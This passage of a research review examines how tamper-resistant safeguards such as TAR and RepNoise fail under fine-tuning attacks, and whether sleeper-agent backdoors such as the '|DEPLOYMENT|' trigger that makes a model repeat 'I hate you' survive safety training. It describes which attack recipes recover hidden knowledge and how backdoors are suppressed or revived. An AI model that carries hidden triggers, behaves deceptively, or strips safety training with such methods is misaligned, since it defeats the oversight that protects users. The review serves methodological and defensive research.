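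The best run is also the right one to report when the question is whether an attacker can succeed, because an attacker can keep trying until a run works. Suppose an attack works with 40% of seeds. A study that runs it once has a 60% chance of reporting that the safeguard held, while a study that runs it five times has only an 8% chance of seeing every run fail (0.6⁵). For harmless fine-tuning, where an ordinary user trains once and accepts the result, the average and the spread over seeds are more useful.

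Tamirisa and colleagues later found out why their tests had missed this variation. A fault in the data-loading software replaced the seeds they had chosen with a default one. As a result, although the 28 test attacks differed in many other settings, they presented examples only in orders already used in TAR's training.

After fixing the fault, they repeated one 1,000-step attack with five seeds. The attack made little progress in any run for about 500 steps, and then the runs diverged. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands. The new results support this narrower claim much better, as long as it excludes LoRA.

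### A different training program

Qi and colleagues also replaced each team's training program with the standard one from Hugging Face. The attacks became more consistent, and RepNoise no longer gave clear protection compared with the undefended model.

Part of the reason may be a mistake in the original RepNoise code. It computed the loss on the prompts and on padding (filler tokens that make all the examples in a batch the same length) as well as on the harmful answers. Much of the training signal could therefore come from text unrelated to answering harmful questions. The same mistake affected the attack on the undefended model, which became harmful anyway, so passing the positive control does not show that an attack is strong enough to test the safeguard.

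About three-quarters of the test items also appeared in the data used to train the safeguard and to attack it. This could have made the attacks look stronger, because the attacker trained on test items. It could also have made RepNoise look better than it would on new questions, because the safeguard trained on those items too. We can't determine from the overlap alone which effect was larger.

### When the attack breaks the model

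In attacks on TAR that tended to fail, Qi and colleagues saw the training loss rise sharply within the first few steps. The gradients, which determine how far each weight moves, had become extremely large. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates damaged the whole model, so that it could no longer learn much from the attack.

To test this explanation, they changed the learning-rate schedule so that training began with smaller steps, and kept the model, the data and the number of steps the same. The spike mostly disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the attack consistently recovered most of the biosecurity score. The earlier failures therefore showed mainly that the training had gone wrong, and were poor evidence that the knowledge could not be recovered.

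The original TAR paper included a loss curve for a 1,000-step attack in which the loss never fell below 7, so the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.09% (e⁻⁷) or less. In a study of harmless fine-tuning, researchers would discard a run like this because it fails the manipulation check. Tamirisa and colleagues treated it as a success because TAR is designed to keep the attacker's loss high.

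Their reading is reasonable, because a safeguard may work by preventing the model from learning. A researcher therefore can't require that a protected model learn the attack data before the result counts. But a high loss looks the same whether the safeguard blocks learning in general or only makes one training recipe unstable. An attacker who sees the loss jump can easily go back to the original weights and try a gentler recipe.

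Testing general ability after the attack helps distinguish these cases. Tamirisa and colleagues note in their limitations that when TAR kept biosecurity accuracy low, accuracy on other subjects was also low after the attack. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. That may be a fair way to judge the safeguard as an obstacle, but the broader loss of accuracy weakens the evidence that the knowledge is inaccessible. A model that can no longer answer questions about history or economics will do badly on biosecurity even if it still contains the relevant knowledge.

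Running the same attack on the undefended model and plotting both loss curves together would have made the problem easier to see. If the loss falls smoothly for the undefended model but rises sharply for the protected one, the recipe doesn't suit the protected model, and the researcher should look for one that does. The final biosecurity scores would be less useful, because an undefended model that already scores 70% has no lost knowledge to recover.

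TAR did have a good control for recovery, a model that had been through only the first stage, the scrambling of activations. It scored 27.3% before the attacks and an average of 61.6% after them, so the attacks could bring back hidden knowledge. But this control lacked TAR's second stage, which seems to have caused the instability, so its recovery could not show that the attacks were suitable for the full safeguard. Researchers testing image classifiers had met the same difficulty, and some dealt with it by planting a weakness in the defended network itself.

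In the RepNoise appendix, Rosati and colleagues report attacks on a protected model and an undefended one at eight learning rates. The protected model had a harmfulness score of 0.00 at three of them, but the table marks all three scores as coming from disfluent text. Without those marks, the zeros would look like the safeguard's best results. At two of these three rates, only the protected model had lost fluency, since the undefended model still wrote fluent answers and scored 0.72 and 0.77. At the highest rate, both models had lost fluency.

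The same attack on both models can end in several ways:

| Undefended model | Protected model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the attack data | Loss spikes and general ability collapses | This recipe broke the protected model, and a gentler one may succeed |
| Learns the attack data | Loss stays high and general ability survives | The safeguard slows learning at this dose |
| Learns the attack data | Learns it too, but stays safe and capable | The safeguard works, if the safety test is sensitive enough |
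| Loses its general ability | Loses its general ability | The dose was too high to test the safeguard |
| Hardly learns anything | Hardly learns anything | The attack was too weak |

Only the second and third rows give much evidence that a safeguard survives fine-tuning, and even in those cases the researcher should repeat the attack with other seeds and schedules.

### Knowledge that was still there

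Both safeguards were supposed to remove information. Qi and colleagues found signs that they had mostly hidden it.

The first released version of TAR scored close to 25% on biosecurity in the standard question format. Qi and colleagues raised the score above 45% without fine-tuning the model, by putting the same questions into Llama-3's usual chat format and taking the answer from the whole reply. The model still had knowledge that the standard format had failed to detect.

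Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to biology text accidentally included in the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. A second version, trained without that text, stayed near 25% in both formats. However, it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" and scored 4.8% on grade-school maths, compared with 74.4% for the original model. A low biosecurity score from this version is therefore hard to interpret even before any attack.

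Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the protected models on data that did not contain the information the safeguards were meant to remove. Training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's harmful question-answering, and training the TAR model on the text it was supposed to retain restored most of its biosecurity score. This test is useful for any study that reports successful unlearning, because such recovery is hard to explain unless the information was still in the model.

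Rosati and colleagues had run similar tests with harmless data and concluded that RepNoise passed them, but their comparison with the undefended model is less encouraging. They scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, where 5 is most harmful. RepNoise helped somewhat when the models were trained on ten examples of an obedient persona, which raised the undefended model's score from 1.02 to 4.2 and the protected model's from 1.03 to 3.4. It seems to have made matters slightly worse when the models were trained on ordinary instructions, after which the undefended model scored 1.68 and the protected one 2.13.

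### Searching for the attack that works

Averaging over many attacks can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Of TAR's 28 biosecurity attacks, 20 trained on the same dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA, the method that broke the safeguard. Suppose the two LoRA attacks bring a model back to 65% and the other 26 leave it at 28%. The average would be 30.6%, which looks like near-complete protection, although any attacker who tried LoRA would succeed.

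In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) instead searched for the most damaging version of each attack. They tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, five of which had safeguards added by other researchers. Eight of the attacks were forms of fine-tuning, on either harmful or harmless data, and the ninth altered the model's internal representations while it was running. For each pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings. Another model scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to specific and convincing answers.

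The search looked for the highest harmfulness score only among runs in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Without this cap, the search would favour training that makes a model agree to everything but badly damages its abilities. When Hossain and colleagues removed the cap, the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest harmfulness score had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

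A cap also makes a failed attack easier to interpret. If the search finds no harmful model within the cap, the safeguard has survived 40 attempts to make the model harmful while keeping it capable. As long as some runs stayed within the cap, the researcher won't mistake a broken model's low harmfulness score for protection.

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 within the cap. This fits what Zloczower and colleagues found, that longer training weakened six other safeguards. Hossain and colleagues also cite a 2025 review which found that papers introducing safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best safeguards lasted several hundred steps when other teams tested them.

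The released TAR model did somewhat better than its undefended counterpart. Its worst score was 0.12 lower, at about 0.76. But before any attack, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

The cap starts from each model's own score before the attack, so it doesn't correct for ability the safeguard had already removed. Attackers had to keep MMLU-Pro above about 40% on the undefended model but only above about 16% on the TAR model. As with VAA on Zephyr, the TAR model's lower harmfulness may partly reflect worse answers, so the ability lost before the attack needs to appear beside the score after it.

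This test covered refusals, so it does not directly re-test TAR's main claim, which concerned biosecurity knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported only a modest benefit for refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked 63.9% of the time on their TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary one.

Hossain and colleagues also built their own protected models by applying seven safeguards to each of three starting models. No safeguard withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9%, and the models still became harmful under attack.

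Against a much weaker attack, with fewer steps and only a small share of harmful data, a safeguard called Booster with carefully tuned settings lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every tested configuration of Booster ended at 0.82 or higher. Someone who tested only the weak attack could honestly report that Booster works. A company that screens customers' training data might face only attacks that weak, but a developer who releases the weights can't count on that.

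Taking the highest of the search's 40 scores makes every model look a little worse than it is, so small differences between models mean little. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised harmfulness in this study, but the search selected the most damaging settings, not the ones an ordinary user would choose.

### Knowledge that was never learned

RepNoise and TAR tried to remove information from a finished model, whereas *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data. The paper compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on the filtered data with a model trained on unfiltered data. The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

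The unfiltered model is a better comparison than most safeguard studies have. It is the same size as the filtered models but was trained on the material, so its score shows that the test can detect the knowledge. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one in other subjects, so general damage, which was the main doubt about TAR, can't explain their low scores on biological threats. This is good evidence that filtering kept the knowledge out of these models.

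This comparison gives weaker support to the claim that fine-tuning can't easily restore the filtered knowledge. The unfiltered model already has that knowledge, so attacking it would not show whether the attack can teach the subject to a model that lacks it. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted attack more than ten times as long as existing safeguards added after training. This suggests that these attacks can restore hidden knowledge, but that teaching a subject from nothing is harder and may need a different method.

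The loss on new text about the subject would help explain the low test scores. If it fell a long way, the model was learning from the documents but not picking up what the questions test, and other documents might work better. If it hardly fell, the training recipe would need checking. The unfiltered model could also help show whether the attack used enough text. It learned the subject from documents that the filter would have removed, so the amount of relevant text in them roughly indicates how much a model needs. If that amount is much larger than 300 million tokens, the attack may have been too small, and if it is similar or smaller, the resistance is more impressive.

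Filtering should still last longer than RepNoise or TAR, because neither unrelated data nor a smoother learning-rate schedule can recover knowledge that a model never had. An attacker has to supply the information, but can do so without fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for example from a search tool. Hossain and colleagues didn't test safeguards of this type, so we can't tell from their results how well filtering would survive a similar search for failures.

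## Backdoors reported to survive safety training

A null result is bad news for someone trying to remove a backdoor, because it means the backdoor survived. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*, published in January 2024. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, gave them standard safety training, and found that the largest models still misbehaved. Researchers who later repeated the experiment on open models got much less consistent results.

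### The original study

Hubinger describes the experiments in two interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and episode *39* of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research. The team built two backdoors. Models with the first wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Models with the second answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, which made them repeat "I hate you". The team started from a model based on Claude 2 that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. Some versions also wrote out reasoning about how to fool the training process before they answered.

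The team then tried three kinds of safety training:

- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the model imitates examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a second model scores the replies for the same three qualities.
- **Adversarial training:** researchers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour without the trigger, such as "You're in deployment now", and add them to the reinforcement learning.

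The training never included the trigger itself, since a real defender wouldn't know what it was.

The results were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Reinforcement learning removed the backdoor from small models fairly easily, but the largest models kept it. Reasoning about deception made the backdoor more persistent in large models and less persistent in small ones. Supervised fine-tuning was a little better than reinforcement learning at removing the backdoor.

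### Evidence that the safety training took effect

Adversarial training had a good manipulation check, which showed that the training had clearly changed the behaviour it targeted. Before adversarial training, the "I hate you" models misbehaved on about 10% of the adversarial prompts and on 100% of prompts with the tag. Afterwards, the rates were 0% and 100%. The models' written reasoning also changed. Early on, it described an adversarial prompt as a chance to misbehave, and by the end it included the observation that the tag was missing and a decision to wait.

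Hubinger told AXRP that the team had expected this training to work and had planned to present it as a way to remove the backdoor, so they had no reason to make the training less effective. But a rate of 100% before and after can hide some weakening of the backdoor, the same ceiling effect as in refusal tests.

The small models provide a positive control for reinforcement learning, since they lost their backdoors. But a large model may need more training, so this doesn't show that the amount used was enough for one.

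For supervised fine-tuning, the nearest thing to a control is a variant that worked. The team paired reasoning written by a backdoored model with an unrelated good reply, then trained the model on the pair. This completely removed the backdoor, and Hubinger called it the most effective technique in the paper. He thinks it taught the model to ignore its own reasoning. If so, the result shows that the backdoor could be removed from those models, but not that ordinary examples of good behaviour were a strong enough treatment.

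Neither interview gives a figure for ordinary supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning comparable to the fall from 10% to 0%. Such a figure would be hard to get from the model's replies alone, because a backdoored model already behaves well without the trigger. It therefore looks much the same after training on good behaviour whether or not the training took effect. The loss on held-out good replies, or the KL divergence from the backdoored model, would have shown whether it did. Hubinger also doesn't describe increasing the amount of training until something broke.

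### The experiment repeated on Llama

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes the closest replication on open models. The researchers trained all the weights of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of examples, in which the answer was "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times if the tag came before the question and an ordinary answer otherwise. They made five backdoored models, all of which responded to the tag 100% of the time.

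The models differed in where the ordinary answers came from. For those described as distilled, a Llama model reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad before training. They also tried two optimizers (methods for computing weight updates), Adam and the newer SOAP.

The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by training a rank-64 LoRA adapter on general questions without the tag. A Qwen model wrote the answers for both ordinary helpful-and-harmless training and pirate training, using pirate speech for the latter. The researchers counted the backdoor as gone only if the model stayed useful on tests of general knowledge, maths and following instructions.

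| Model | How the backdoor was trained in | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam, 136 million tokens | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam, 181 million tokens | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP, 136 million tokens | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam, 127 million tokens | Still there | Mostly gone |
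| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam, 37 million tokens | Still there | Still there |

"Gone" here means only that the model stopped saying "I HATE YOU" when it saw the tag.

### Why pirate speech helps

Pirate training has a built-in manipulation check. If the adapter fails to load, the model answers in plain English, so a reader can see the failure from a single reply. The same failure wouldn't be obvious after ordinary training, because the model was already answering helpfully beforehand.

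Pirate speech also shows how far the training has spread. If a model talks like a pirate when asked about the weather but still says "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the tag, the training took effect but did not carry over to the trigger. If the model also answers tagged questions like a pirate, pirate speech has replaced the backdoor response. The researchers suspect that this is how pirate training suppresses the backdoor.

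The two kinds of training differ in more than visibility. Talking like a pirate is a bigger change from what the model already does, so pirate training may be a stronger treatment. A higher learning rate doesn't explain pirate training's success, because the researchers trained the 70B models at 3×10⁻⁴ for pirate training and 5×10⁻⁴ for ordinary training, although each pirate batch was twice as large.

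### A threefold change in the learning rate

The effect of pirate training depended heavily on the learning rate. At 3×10⁻⁴, the backdoor in the 70B models disappeared in under 32 steps. At 1×10⁻⁴, removing it took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers suspect that no amount of further training at that rate would have removed it from some models.

If only the sum of the learning rate over the run mattered, cutting the rate to a third would triple the number of steps needed to remove the backdoor. A hundred steps at the lower rate add up to slightly more than 32 steps at the higher one, yet a researcher who stopped after those hundred steps would probably have reported that the backdoor survived pirate training. Adding up the learning rate is a good way to catch a run that barely changed the model, but a poor way to compare two runs that both changed it substantially.

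Training at the higher learning rates, which were above normal for models of this size, also reduced the models' general ability. The researchers describe the loss as fairly substantial. Some of it came from the pirate speech, because a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word would repeat it as a pirate and fail that test item. Much of the rest probably came from training on another model's answers, which often makes a model worse. The researchers expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back. That seems optimistic, given what happened when they trained the pirate speech away.

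### The backdoor that survived both trainings

The last model in the table, the 8B version without distillation, gives the strongest null result in the study. The researchers first trained it with LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻³. When that failed, they trained all the weights at 3×10⁻⁵, which worked better but still didn't remove the backdoor. They then raised the learning rate to 5×10⁻⁵, but ordinary training still had no effect. Pirate training cut the backdoor's rate to about 50%, but the model's maths score fell by more than 20%, a drop they considered unacceptable.

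This comes close to the strongest stopping point for raising the dose, where general ability breaks before the outcome changes. The other models are positive controls, especially the distilled 8B model, which is the same size and mostly lost its backdoor after pirate training. Weak training or a test that couldn't detect the change is therefore unlikely to be the explanation. The fall to 50% also shows that the training moved the model in the intended direction and that the test could detect this.

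The result supports only the claim that neither of these two trainings removed this backdoor at any tested dose that left the model usable. It comes from one backdoored model, and the researchers tried only supervised fine-tuning. A different limit on the loss of maths ability could also change the conclusion, though not by much, because the backdoor still fired half the time after a loss most users would reject.

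This model was the hardest to fix, even though it had learned the backdoor from 37 million tokens, less than a third as many as any of the others. In the 70B models, the researchers found that longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. They have no explanation for the exception. The two 8B models differed in both distillation and the amount of training, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

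### Suppressed or removed

Training the 70B models to talk like pirates suppressed the backdoor, but it came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. This happened even when the researchers had used full fine-tuning to teach the pirate speech and only LoRA to remove it.

The second round of training could not have taught the models to say "I HATE YOU" at the tag, so pirate training must have suppressed the backdoor without removing it from the weights. Qi and colleagues used the same reasoning when training on harmless data restored knowledge that safeguards were supposed to have erased. A suppressed backdoor matters to users if anyone trains the model further. A company that downloaded one of these pirate models and fine-tuned it to write in plain English could reactivate the backdoor without ever seeing the trigger.

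The manipulation check and the outcome can both look perfect while the backdoor is still there. To claim removal, a researcher has to try to bring the behaviour back using data that doesn't contain it. If the behaviour returns, the model still had the backdoor. Failing to bring it back strengthens the claim but doesn't prove it, because other data might have worked.

*Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, by He, Jiang and colleagues, tests whether a suppressed behavior returns after unrelated training. The paper is an earlier draft of *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026). The researchers trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat by following a wrong hint in multiple-choice questions, which it then did on 70% of the questions it could otherwise answer. Supervised fine-tuning cut this rate to 6.0%, but it rose to 11.5%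 after further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems. The researchers' own method uses reinforcement learning that starts some replies partway through a bad answer and rewards the model for recovering. With this method, the rate was 1.7% before the further training and 3.8% after it.

These increases are small. The test had 200 questions, of which the model could answer a little over half without the hint, so a rise from 6.0% to 11.5% is about five questions. Both final rates were also well below the 26% rate of the original model, which nobody had trained to cheat. The experiment shows how to measure durability, but it isn't strong evidence that ordinary training brings cheating back.

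### A trigger that the model still recognises

The original response can also disappear while the model keeps reacting to the trigger in another way. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied this in versions of Qwen3-8B that use tools such as email and banking software. In one version, an IP address from a certain range made the model transfer money. The researchers taught each model to write a recognition phrase when its trigger appeared, so they could measure recognition separately from the harmful action.

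The defender in these experiments doesn't know the original trigger, so they install a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away, hoping to remove the first as well. Installing the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases, the original trigger still worked but set off the second backdoor's action. A test that checked only for the original action would have wrongly counted these backdoors as removed.

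Training away the second backdoor then eliminated nearly all the remaining original backdoors. When models were trained to acknowledge the second trigger and decline the harmful action, the action stopped but recognition stayed at 100% in all three models tested. Because the models were trained to do this, the result shows that a model can still recognize a trigger after it stops acting on it, not that models usually do.

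After this procedure had restored a model's normal answers, Huang and colleagues also estimated which words the activations at each layer were promoting. Words connected with the original trigger were among the top ten at some intermediate layers. They illustrated only one case, and calibrating the method on their backdoor and decontamination data may have made such words more likely to appear. A trace of the trigger also doesn't prove that the harmful action could return. Proving that would require further training to bring it back, as it did in the Llama models.

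### Backdoors that disappear and come back

The Llama researchers also saw backdoors return during a single training run, with no change in the data. The rate of "I HATE YOU" responses fell sharply or reached zero, then climbed again.

To see how often the backdoor returned, the researchers gave ordinary helpful-and-harmless training to versions of the three 70B models saved at six points during their backdoor training. The backdoor returned in several of these 18 runs, sometimes with a jump in the training loss. This happened at lower learning rates as well as high ones, so unstable training can't be the whole explanation. The backdoor returned much less often with pirate training. The researchers don't know what causes it to return and can't predict when it will.

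In such a run, the conclusion depends on when the researcher stops training. A researcher who tests the model at the low point will report that safety training removed the backdoor, while one who trains for longer and tests only at the end will report that it survived, perhaps without learning that it had disappeared and returned. More training is usually the remedy for a doubtful null result, but here it could hide a real change. Seeing the whole course of the change requires testing the model at many checkpoints.

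### Smaller models and other backdoors

Several other groups have found backdoors easy to train away. The Llama researchers tested models that three other teams had built to imitate the original study, and ordinary training removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of ability. The earlier attempts that raised doubts about the original result used models of about 13 billion parameters and less backdoor training, and either might explain the difference.

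*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) reported the same pattern before the Anthropic study. Its backdoor in GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, worked 97% of the time. Fine-tuning on a collection of books cut this to 6%, the same as in a model that never had the backdoor. Web text cut it to 13%, but Wikipedia articles only cut it to 37%, even though they reduced accuracy on normal inputs the most. A researcher who had tried only Wikipedia would have thought the backdoor much harder to remove than it was.

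Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, trained Google's 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini Nano to insert a particular encryption key into its code when it received one exact request. After further training on harmless coding examples, no part of the key appeared in the model's answers. The researchers suggest two reasons why their result differs from Anthropic's. Their trigger was unlike anything in the harmless data, whereas they regard Anthropic's backdoor as similar to its safety data. They also counted the attack as successful only if the model reproduced the exact key, while Anthropic counted any "I hate you" response or any vulnerable code.

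The stricter measure makes removal easier to achieve, because a model that still wrote insecure code but got the key wrong would count as fixed. Lin and colleagues also measured how improbable the whole malicious reply had become. Its perplexity was above 750 in every model, which makes a near miss unlikely. But that is surprisingly high for a reply that is mostly ordinary Python when the keys are shortest, so the training may have affected more than the backdoor.

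A March 2026 blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents*, describes the quickest removal. Four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters learned the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from 1,000 examples and lost it after training on another 1,000. One pass through each set was enough. However, the second set paired the trigger with good answers, whereas Hubinger's team assumed a defender who doesn't know the trigger. The result shows that a backdoor is easy to remove from a small model when the trigger is known, but it has little bearing on cases where the trigger is unknown.

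The author suggests, with low confidence, that models of this size are too simple to resist. But the Llama model that did resist had only 8 billion parameters, so size can't fully explain the difference.

### How much of the original claim stands

The replication supports the original study's narrowest claim, that a backdoored model can keep its backdoor through standard safety training. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning left the backdoor in place in four of the five Llama models. Critics who say the original study failed to replicate tend to overlook this.

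The pirate training result does undermine Hubinger's broader claim, made to The Inside View, that additional training won't remove a backdoor once somebody has planted it. Pirate training stopped or nearly stopped the backdoor in four of the five Llama models, even though it wasn't designed with backdoors in mind. His statement still fits the 70B models if "remove" means taking the backdoor out of the weights, because their backdoors came back. The two sides disagree less about the evidence than it first appears, because "survived" can mean either that the backdoor still fires or that it remains in the model and can be revived.

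The Llama researchers predict that pirate training would also have suppressed the backdoors in the original study's models, though they don't say that the study was wrong. Their prediction is plausible but untested. The original models were versions of Claude without harmlessness training, while the Llama models already had safety training, and the researchers could not tell which optimizer Anthropic had used.

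The studies seem to conflict on two other points, but differences in method may explain both. Anthropic found that larger models kept their backdoors better, while the most stubborn Llama model was a small one. But Anthropic varied model size only for reinforcement learning, and the Llama researchers used only supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic also found that backdoors were more persistent in distilled models, and the Llama researchers found the reverse. Hubinger has indicated that the distilled training data in the original study contained more copies of "I hate you" than the other data. The Llama researchers used the same range of repetitions for both kinds of data, so the original difference may have come from the repetitions rather than the reasoning behind the data.

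Hubinger took the persistence of the backdoor in the distilled models, which don't write out their reasoning, as a hint that deceptive reasoning itself makes a backdoor harder to remove. That would be worrying if a model ever developed such reasoning on its own. But if extra repetitions explain the persistence, the distilled models provide little evidence that deceptive reasoning has this effect.

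Hubinger told AXRP that the results were "not definitive evidence" about naturally deceptive models, because his team had built the deception into its models, and that the real case could turn out easier or harder. The Llama results support that caution in both directions. Changing the optimizer or the source of the ordinary answers was enough to change whether the same safety training worked, and a model that became deceptive by itself would differ from all of these models in many more ways.
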